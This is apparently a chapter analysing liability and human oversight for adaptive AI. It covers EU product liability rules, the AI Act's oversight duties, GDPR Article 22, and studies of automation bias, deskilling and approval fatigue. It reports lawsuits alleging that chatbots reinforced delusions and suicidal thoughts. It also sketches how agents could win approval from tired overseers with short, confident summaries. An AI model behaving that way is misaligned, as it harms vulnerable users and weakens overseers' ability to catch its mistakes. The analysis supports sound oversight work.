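The man could claim compensation for somebody's fault or for a defect in the app. In a fault claim, usually called negligence in English-speaking countries, he has to prove that someone who owed him a duty of care failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused his injury. American courts sometimes decide what is reasonable with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm.

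Suppose a warning about doses that look too large for the meal would cost the app's developer €60 per user and remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing €100,000. P × L is then €100, which is more than €60, so the developer should have added the warning. The formula assumes that the defendant could have taken the precaution and had some idea of the risk. These assumptions resemble the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility.

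In a defect claim, the man has to prove that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused his injury, but not that the developer was careless. The traditional rules assumed that a manufacturer lost control of a product once it was sold. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. That defence makes sense for a ladder that its owner left out in the rain, but much less for an app that becomes dangerous through the learning its developer intended.

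### The new EU rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) drops the assumption that a manufacturer's control ends with the sale. Its rules are due to apply from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or online and whether or not the user pays, and they treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. But information is not a product, so these rules don't make the publisher of an e-book liable for a dangerous recipe. A chatbot's advice is hard to classify because it is information that software composes for one person. The insulin app is easier to classify because it calculates a dose.

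As long as a manufacturer can supply updates, it keeps control of the product and cannot escape liability by showing that a defect in its software arose after the sale. Courts must also take account of a product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, but the risk that software will learn the wrong thing from its users is already well known. Matthias's responsibility gap matters less here, because a manufacturer can owe compensation without deserving blame.

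The Directive also makes a claim easier to prove. If the man presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has and to compile it in a form he can understand. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, he only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to his injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link unless the developer proves otherwise.

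The man's carelessness may reduce his compensation or rule it out. But under the Directive, manufacturers are also expected to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lack of concentration. His failure to read the dose could therefore count against him as carelessness and against the developer as something it should have planned for.

Someone who never used the system is in a stronger position, because a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. If the patient with the incomplete discharge letter proved that the assistant was defective, she could claim her full loss from its manufacturer even though her doctor signed the letter.

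The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a client who loses money through an accountant's AI-assisted mistake needs another basis for a claim.

Member states have to turn the Directive into national law, and most had not done so by late summer 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. People generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it.

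The 1985 rules still cover products that were already on the market. But if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the new Directive treats the modified system as newly released. An assistant launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules because of what it learns in 2027.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The new Directive makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, but claims against a careless doctor, hospital or employer still depend on national fault law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and presume that those who refused had breached their duty of care.

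The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. A claimant would have had to prove the defendant's fault, show that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output, and prove that the output led to the harm. The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

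The proposal might have done little for people harmed by symbiotic AI. It excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a human made the harmful decision, on the grounds that claimants could trace the harm to the human in the usual way. Tracing the harm is much harder when the human and the AI have adapted to each other for a year. Wilson and colleagues add that the exclusion gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop without specifying what the human did.

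### Who changed whom?

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness or the product's defect. When a person and a system have shaped each other, each side can start its account of the harm with what the other did. The app's developer would start with the two extra units of insulin that the man added every evening, while the man would start with a design that treated his corrections as a guide to every future dinner.

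Both accounts may be true, and the law allows for harm with several causes. In California, for example, a defendant's conduct generally only has to be a substantial factor in causing the harm. The man doesn't have to prove that the app influenced him before he influenced it, but he has to show that its design made a real difference.

In cases about drugs and chemicals, American courts distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in the plaintiff's case. The experiments in which sycophantic models left people more convinced that they were right may help establish general causation, but they cannot show what a particular user would have done without the model.

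Specific causation is easier to investigate in the insulin case. An engineer with the right records could run the app without the adjustments it had learned and compare the two doses. But nobody can rerun the man's year to see whether he would have checked a different app more carefully. In lawsuits over chatbots, much of the alleged harm comes from changes in what users believed and wanted, so most of the dispute is about effects that can't be tested by a rerun.

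### The American chatbot suits

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), Conway accepted that the app could be treated as a product in a product liability claim. She limited this to defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed, a distinction similar to the EU's between software and information.

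The companies had also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway found that they had not shown this at such an early stage, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. The ruling is one trial judge's view of what Garcia could try to prove.

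In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their allegation that ChatGPT had moved "into the role of confidant and therapist". They also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If so, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the precaution was too expensive.

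OpenAI replied that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that Raine told the chatbot he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed the death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, including bypassing its safety measures.

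The earlier risk factors are relevant to causation, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed, since a product can harm someone who was already vulnerable. The referrals are evidence that safeguards existed, but they may also help his parents, who can ask why the conversations continued after so many signs of danger.

By February 2026 a California court had coordinated twelve similar suits in San Francisco, including the Raines'. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the first eight cases, of people aged 16 to 48. A court may expect more caution from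 an adult than from a child, but less from someone whose judgement the product is alleged to have damaged.

In one week in October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco at the start of December, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

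One of those families lost a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He said "flourishing" and the Greek word for it came up 32 times in three sessions. A chat log can provide this kind of evidence, but a word count doesn't show who raised the subject or what Mathias would have come to believe without the chatbot.

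Some claims concern medical decisions. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. OpenAI could argue that the users should have asked a doctor, and the plaintiffs could answer that the users didn't because of ChatGPT's advice.

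Other claims concern harm to people besides the user. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Victims in such cases did nothing to steer the chatbot, so the dispute is over how much the company should have foreseen and whether the user's crime breaks the causal link.

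Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit or to pause it while a related case continued in state court. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who caused the deaths.

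### The professional who signs

A professional who signs AI-assisted work usually owes clients or patients the same duty as if she had done it alone. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The fine punished them for misleading the court and did not compensate a client, but in a negligence case a court would similarly consider whether they should have checked the citations. Looking up a case takes minutes, and a false citation can lose a lawsuit, so the burden of checking (B) is clearly smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (P × L).

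In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology's digest, Htin considers a much harder case. A hospital buys an AI tool because it can detect tumours from patterns in scans that no human can see. A doctor cannot see what the tool has found, so the burden of verifying it (B) is practically infinite, and she is not negligent under the Hand formula. But if a law requires her to oversee the tool effectively, she breaches that duty just by using it. Htin concludes that such a law makes the breach unavoidable and turns the human into a "liability sponge" for faults in the system, much like a moral crumple zone.

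The argument is convincing for those scans, but most professionals can check any single piece of AI-assisted work. They have more trouble checking all of it, month after month. Suppose a doctor catches 99 per cent of an assistant's errors and meets 200 errors in a year. Her chance of catching them all is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent, so she will probably miss at least one. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, so one miss is not automatically a breach. But a judge who sees only the error that hurt a patient may give her little credit for the errors she caught. Htin also points out this danger of hindsight.

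Htin would keep negligence but move much of the duty away from the person who signs off on the decision. An organisation that uses AI would be negligent if it gave someone an oversight role without designing the work so that a human could do it. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume its developer negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This goes further than the EU's Directive, under which a claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The standard could become too easy a defence, because a developer might complete the paperwork without testing what its assistant does after a year with the same doctor.

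In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss argue that the law should be less concerned with whether a human is nominally in the loop than with who gave the system its authority. They say an organisation that lets an AI system act without prior review should take on legal duties because of that choice, and should define the system's authority in advance. On this view, a hospital that bought a tool nobody can check could not blame the doctor for failing to check it.

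This is fairer to the doctor, and it works well when an organisation explicitly decides to let software send payments or reject job applications. It is harder to apply to a case like the discharge letters, where the hospital might truthfully say that it authorised only drafts. To cover such a case, the duty would have to include finding out how much people were delegating in practice.

### Dividing the loss

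Lawmakers have broadly three ways to allocate the cost of harm from a jointly shaped decision.

| Rule | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user pays if she was careless | Users check the output | The provider can rely on warnings instead of fixing the design, and users may not notice gradual changes |
| The provider pays for defects, careless or not | The provider tests how the system adapts and keeps records | The provider may remove useful adaptation or raise prices, and professional users may check less |
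| Each pays according to its control | Each takes the precautions within its power | Courts need detailed records to work out the shares |

Holding the user liable makes little sense in the insulin app case. The man already has a strong reason to avoid collapsing, so more liability would hardly make him more careful, while the developer would have less reason to add the warning. A doctor's mistakes, by contrast, injure someone else, so if the provider always paid, she would lose one of her reasons to read what she signs.

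Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development, and partly because a single test for defects suits products that don't change. The second objection has little force against the new Directive, whose test for defects takes into account what a product learns while its manufacturer controls it. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The general worry about innovation is harder to dismiss, but if providers don't pay for the harm their products cause, the people injured have to bear the loss.

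Shared liability seems the fairest of the three, and courts already use a version of it. If a California jury decided that the man with diabetes was 30 per cent at fault, he would recover 70 per cent of his loss. But fixed shares can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. The warning costs €60 per user and prevents an average loss of €100, so a developer that pays the whole loss will add it. A developer that expects to pay only half would spend €60 to save €50, so it will leave the warning out. If the man pays the other half, he has no reason to spend €60 on an equivalent safeguard either, so neither of them prevents the accident.

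Courts can reduce this problem by basing each party's share of liability on the precautions it failed to take as well as on how much control it had. If the developer knew it would owe most of the compensation for leaving out a cheap warning, it would probably add one. Htin takes a similar principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, the "cheapest cost avoider", which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For gradual changes in an adaptive system, that will often be the provider, because it can compare thousands of users while each user sees only her own case.

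Under the Directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can demand the full amount from any of them, and so shouldn't have to wait while they argue about percentages. The company that pays can then try to recover the others' shares. A patient could therefore claim from the company that sold the assistant even if the defect was in another company's language model. This rule doesn't cover the doctor or the hospital unless they also count as manufacturers or suppliers. Claims against them still depend on national fault law, and therefore on how much checking a court thinks it reasonable to expect of a human.

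## What does the law on human oversight assume, and when does the assumption fail?

In negligence cases, courts decide how much checking was reasonable only after someone has been harmed. The EU's AI Act tries to settle the question in advance for some systems by requiring a human overseer. This can work only if the overseer can judge the output by a standard that doesn't come from the system. A recruiter can judge a computer's ranking of applicants this way if she reads the applications herself. The doctor who has spent a year adapting to his letter-writing assistant is much less able to judge its letters independently.

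### What the AI Act requires

The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, concerns high-risk AI systems. Providers must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

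- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers separate duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. Deployers that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants would therefore need a trained person with the power to reject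 the ranking.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that these duties are too light. Providers have to specify oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to implement them. That reading may be too pessimistic. Article 26 mentions the deployer's freedom to organise its resources when "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that deployers can't ignore those measures. Their point about monitoring is stronger. Deployers have to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, and instructions written before the sale can't cover much of what an assistant will learn from one doctor in a year.

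None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

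The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally exempts a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether learning from users counts as a design change by itself. The Act's definition of a related term, "substantial modification", excludes changes that the provider planned for in its first assessment. The new product liability rules are stricter, since continuous learning can make an old system count as newly released.

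### What falls outside

Most creative work with AI is not high-risk, so Article 14 does not require anyone to oversee it. Private use is even further from this requirement, because a private user is not a deployer under the European Commission's *Article 3*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act also keeps a separate exemption for private use. These rules apply to the cases in earlier chapters as follows.

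| Use | Deployer | High-risk? | Must anyone assign an overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer works on her story for pleasure | None | No | No |
| She writes articles for the newspaper | The newspaper | Almost certainly not | No |
| The doctor signs discharge letters | The hospital | Perhaps not, if the provider sells the assistant only for drafting | Only if it is high-risk |
| The man with diabetes uses the insulin app | None | Possibly, as a medical device | No, though the provider would have to make oversight possible |
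| An employer ranks job applicants | The employer | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 |

The insulin app may be the most troubling of these cases. If it is high-risk, its provider has to design it so that a person can oversee it, but the only person available is the man using it, who accepts the doses without reading them.

Article 6 also exempts some systems in the sensitive areas, provided that they pose no significant risk and don't profile people. One ground for exemption is that the system only improves the result of a completed human activity. This is reasonable for a program that corrects the grammar of a finished report. It is harder to apply when a person and an assistant have passed drafts back and forth for months, because there may be no completed human activity to improve.

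All providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems, must also support the development of AI literacy among their staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Before the 2026 amendment, they had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of it. The amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The newspaper would meet this duty by offering its writers suitable training, even if some learned little from it.

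The ban on harmful manipulation in Article 5 also applies at every level of risk, and has done since February 2025. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be an effect of the technique rather than its aim. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission's guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

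Ordinary co-adaptation will rarely meet these conditions. An assistant that learns which openings the writer accepts, and offers more of them, doesn't deceive her, and a gradual change in her taste is not obviously a significant harm. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines list companion chatbots designed to be more engaging, but without manipulative or deceptive practices, among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop taking her medicine would be a much stronger case, though lawyers would still have to show that it used a prohibited technique.

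### The older rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains a different rule. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but she can then usually demand that a human intervene. The rule has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. But it protects only the person the decision is about, so it doesn't help a writer whose assistant has changed her style. It also wouldn't cover the discharge letters unless the software's draft amounted to a decision about the patient.

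The obvious way to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR is to put a human into the process. A bank might have an employee confirm each loan refusal, but she could confirm hundreds a day without reading them. Under the wording of Article 22, this perfunctory step may be enough. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the AI Act's demand for effective oversight can therefore protect people better.

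European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that token human involvement isn't enough to avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court has also made the rule harder to avoid. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender that relies heavily on such a score can't necessarily escape the rule by having an employee send the letter.

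### A gate or a switch

The phrase "human in the loop" covers both the employee who confirms refusals and a supervisor who watches a system and rarely intervenes. Baum and Laux separate these roles by asking what would happen without the person. For them, someone is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her step. She is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by itself but she can prevent, change or override them.

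Suppose the newspaper's assistant writes football reports. If each report appears only after an editor clicks "publish", she is in the loop. If it appears after ten minutes unless she stops it, she is on the loop. When the editor falls asleep, no reports appear under the first arrangement and all of them do under the second. Yet a well-known scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring levels, as if they differed only in degree.

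A person on the loop can intervene by stopping one report before it appears, reviewing a week of reports and adjusting the assistant's settings, or limiting in advance which subjects it may cover. Only the first lets her prevent a particular mistake that the assistant is about to publish. The other two change how it produces later reports.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce the risks AI creates. They hold that oversight is by nature external to the process, so an overseer is always on the loop. A co-creator is in the loop, because the joint product needs her contribution. So co-creation is not oversight, however much the person contributes. The lighthouse story could not exist in its present form without the writer, but this doesn't show that anyone was watching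 for what the assistant might do wrong.

The conclusion that co-creation alone is not oversight seems right. The stronger claim that someone in the loop never acts as an overseer in that role is more doubtful. The definition of an overseer doesn't include standing outside the process. A well-trained doctor who compares every draft letter with the patient's record seems to satisfy it, even though no letter can go out without his signature. Baum and Laux exclude him only because they assume from the start that oversight comes from outside the process.

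The text of the Act is also less strict than the taxonomy. Article 14 warns of automation bias, especially when a system gives recommendations to people who then make the decision, so legislators apparently expected some overseers to be decision-makers. The article also includes a gate for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face. The deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms, so its text doesn't refute them. But a hospital could reasonably argue that the law allows a signing doctor to be the overseer, if the doctor can do the job.

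### Can one person do both?

Baum and Laux accept that a person can be in the loop for one process and on the loop for another at the same time. The driver of a partly automated car is in the loop when she chooses the destination, because the car can't set one without her. She is on the loop while the car steers itself and she is ready to take over.

The writer could similarly work with her assistant from Monday to Thursday and spend Friday reviewing the week's articles, checking facts against her notes and looking for repeated phrases. On Friday she is no longer helping to produce the articles, and she can correct mistakes and change the assistant's settings for the following week. Writing and supervising at separate times is probably better than asking her to do both at once.

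But she brings the same judgement to both. Baum and Laux address this problem with a second distinction, between people who form their judgements independently of a system and people who form them through it. The two distinctions together give four cases.

| | Judges independently | Judges through the system |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a computer's risk score against other evidence | A surgeon sees hidden tissue through an augmented-reality display |
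| On the loop | A supervisor watches warehouse robots on cameras | An intensive-care doctor has learned to see danger as the alarm system does |

The intensive-care doctor is outside the process, where Baum and Laux want an overseer to be. She can override the system's priorities and change its alarm thresholds. But after long use, her sense of what a dangerous pattern looks like comes partly from the system, so she still depends on it and may miss the patterns that it misses. Similarly, the writer will catch a wrong date in her Friday review but may not notice a change in her own taste.

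Baum and Laux distinguish the two kinds of judgement by asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. This test may be too easy to pass. The doctor with the discharge letters would pass because he could always have opened the patient's record, even though he had stopped doing so. Baum and Laux concede that the distinction is a matter of degree and that researchers don't yet know how to measure it.

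Effective oversight therefore depends less on the overseer's position than on whether she has her own view, enough skill to recognise a mistake, and enough attention to notice it.

### Approving a text that misrepresents its author

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first of these in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They recruited 2,939 British writers across three studies. In the largest, 1,501 people each gave their opinion on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points and finally as a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then turned either the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph into a new paragraph. The writers had to edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose between it and their own.

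Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and usually slightly. In 63 per cent of cases, they preferred it to what they had written. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main analysis left out cases in which writers had preferred their own version, so it covers only AI text that writers were willing to use. With AI, the writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. They also seemed less angry, better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English. The effects were largest when the AI was given only a rating or bullet points, but they persisted when it was only improving the writer's full paragraph.

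Writers welcomed some of these changes, such as seeming clearer, but most didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme. In a second study with 669 people, some writers had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to exaggerate political opinions, but this made no reliable difference to how often they edited the text. This is a bad sign for the part of Article 14 that relies on overseers staying aware of automation bias. In the third study, Röttger and colleagues roughly halved the exaggeration by having software choose the least distorted of several drafts, but writers liked the AI's text less.

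The distortion affected readers too. In a game with small sums of real money, readers entrusted slightly more to people who had written with AI. AI-assisted paragraphs also shifted readers' opinions slightly more than unassisted ones did. Both effects were strongest where AI had most changed the impression the writer made.

The study compares two texts by the same person, rather than a text with her beliefs. Someone who writes hesitantly may hold a firmer opinion than her own paragraph suggests, and the AI may have expressed it better. The participants also had little at stake, and none was a trained overseer. A politician would presumably read a speech more carefully before giving it. Still, these writers knew their own opinions better than any outside reviewer could, had full power to change the text, and were explicitly told to use that power. If approval doesn't reliably protect people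 under those conditions, a signature is weak evidence that the signer exercised independent judgement.

### The irony of automation

The worry about skill is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered operators in automated factories and power plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

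Automation makes an operator worse at both monitoring a process and taking it over. Operators keep their skill by using it, so someone who only watches a process gradually loses the ability to run it. She also knows less about its current state than someone who has been controlling it all day. She takes over mainly when something unusual has happened, so she needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a screen on which very little happens. And if a designer chose a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will have difficulty checking those decisions.

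A more reliable machine leaves its operator less prepared for when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people. The discharge letters followed this pattern.

Bainbridge's factory operators started with the skill, whereas someone who learns to write reports with an assistant may never acquire it. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent, but those who are competent when appointed may not remain so. Years of experience with the system are usually taken as a sign of competence, yet they may help erode it.

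### Measured loss of skill

The best-known measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied four clinics in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors then examined some patients with the AI and others without it. The study compared only the examinations done without AI, from the three months before the clinics adopted it and the three months after.

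Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The rate probably fell because they had come to rely on the AI to point out growths and looked less carefully when it was off.

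A doctor who oversees a system that highlights growths has to notice the ones it misses, which means finding them unaided. If she has become worse at that, she will catch fewer of the system's mistakes, even if she and the system together still find more growths than she would alone.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the clinics during those six months. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. With the heavier workload, doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, which suggests that attention fades faster than knowledge or that something besides AI was responsible. The study also doesn't show whether the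 doctors would have regained the skill after a few weeks without the system. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how well they examine patients without it.

### Approval fatigue

An overseer may have the skill and still not use it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper published in August, focuses mainly on AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Agents often ask for permission before they edit a file or run a program. The user then has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. She has to judge whether each step is correct and safe, and what it might lead to, often from a long record that the agent produces faster than she can read.

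After enough approval requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually do no harm, but they fail in the rare cases that oversight is meant to catch, when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a problem.

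Poor approvals may also affect future systems trained on human feedback. Developers often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, they could reward whatever a tired person approves.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose one version of an agent makes good plans 95 per cent of the time and explains them at length, while another makes good plans 90 per cent of the time and writes short, confident summaries. An alert overseer approves every good plan and catches 8 in 10 bad ones. A tired overseer catches no bad plans, but sends back 1 in 20 of the plans with long explanations because the explanations are too much trouble to follow.

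| | Good plans | Approved by the alert overseer | Approved by the tired overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanations | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Short summaries | 90% | 92% | 100% |

A developer who relied on the alert overseer's approvals would keep the better agent, while one who relied on the tired overseer's would choose the worse one. In the second case, the next overseer would get summaries that are easier to approve but contain more mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues propose this loop as a risk but don't measure it, and developers can break it by checking approvals against other evidence, such as whether the finished program works. Still, the steps are plausible, given that people gave higher ratings to flattering answers and to conversations that weakened their own judgement.

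Mitchell and colleagues sum up their case with the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, most of which concerns people who let AI do a task for them. Such people may lose skill because they no longer do the task, whether or not they also supervise the AI. The phrase fits symbiotic AI better than oversight in general, because with symbiotic AI the same person hands over the task and supervises the AI. A separate inspector who audits an assistant once a month and otherwise works without it might keep her skills.

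Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, by learning when to trust them. The first is that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. This explains why adaptation may be slower, but doesn't rule it out. The second, that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up, seems stronger. A user who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to start again when the provider replaces it.

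### The case for the law

Although these findings could cast doubt on legal oversight, the Act's rules are useful because they give identifiable organisations duties to carry out before anyone gets hurt. Without Article 14, a provider could sell a recruitment system that nobody can interrupt or interpret, and the employer might find this out only after rejecting the wrong people. Without Article 26, the employer could assign the checking to an untrained employee with no power to change anything. The duty to keep logs also helps investigators find out afterwards what the system did.

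The Act also requires oversight to be effective, so merely having a person present is not enough. An employer whose overseer approves 500 rankings a day without reading them has probably broken the law by failing to give her the support she needs. Much of the evidence about fatigue and lost skill could therefore help regulators enforce the Act. Mitchell and colleagues themselves treat oversight as essential and want developers and employers to take it more seriously.

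Enforcement will be difficult, though. Baum and Laux point out that there is no agreed measure of when a system is safe enough, and that the same overseer may do well in one workplace and badly in another. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find a similar difficulty in the requirement that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, because awareness is hard to prove in court. They also argue that the Act places too much of the burden on providers, since the bias depends partly on the work setting. For example, only the hospital can give a doctor enough time to act on a provider's on-screen warning.

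The ways people can intervene also have limits. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic shutdown works only if someone can say in advance what should trigger it, and that reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. A hospital can correct a discharge letter if it finds the omission in time, but the man with diabetes cannot take back an injection. Close supervision also costs money and can cancel out much of the benefit of a system that people bought to save themselves work.

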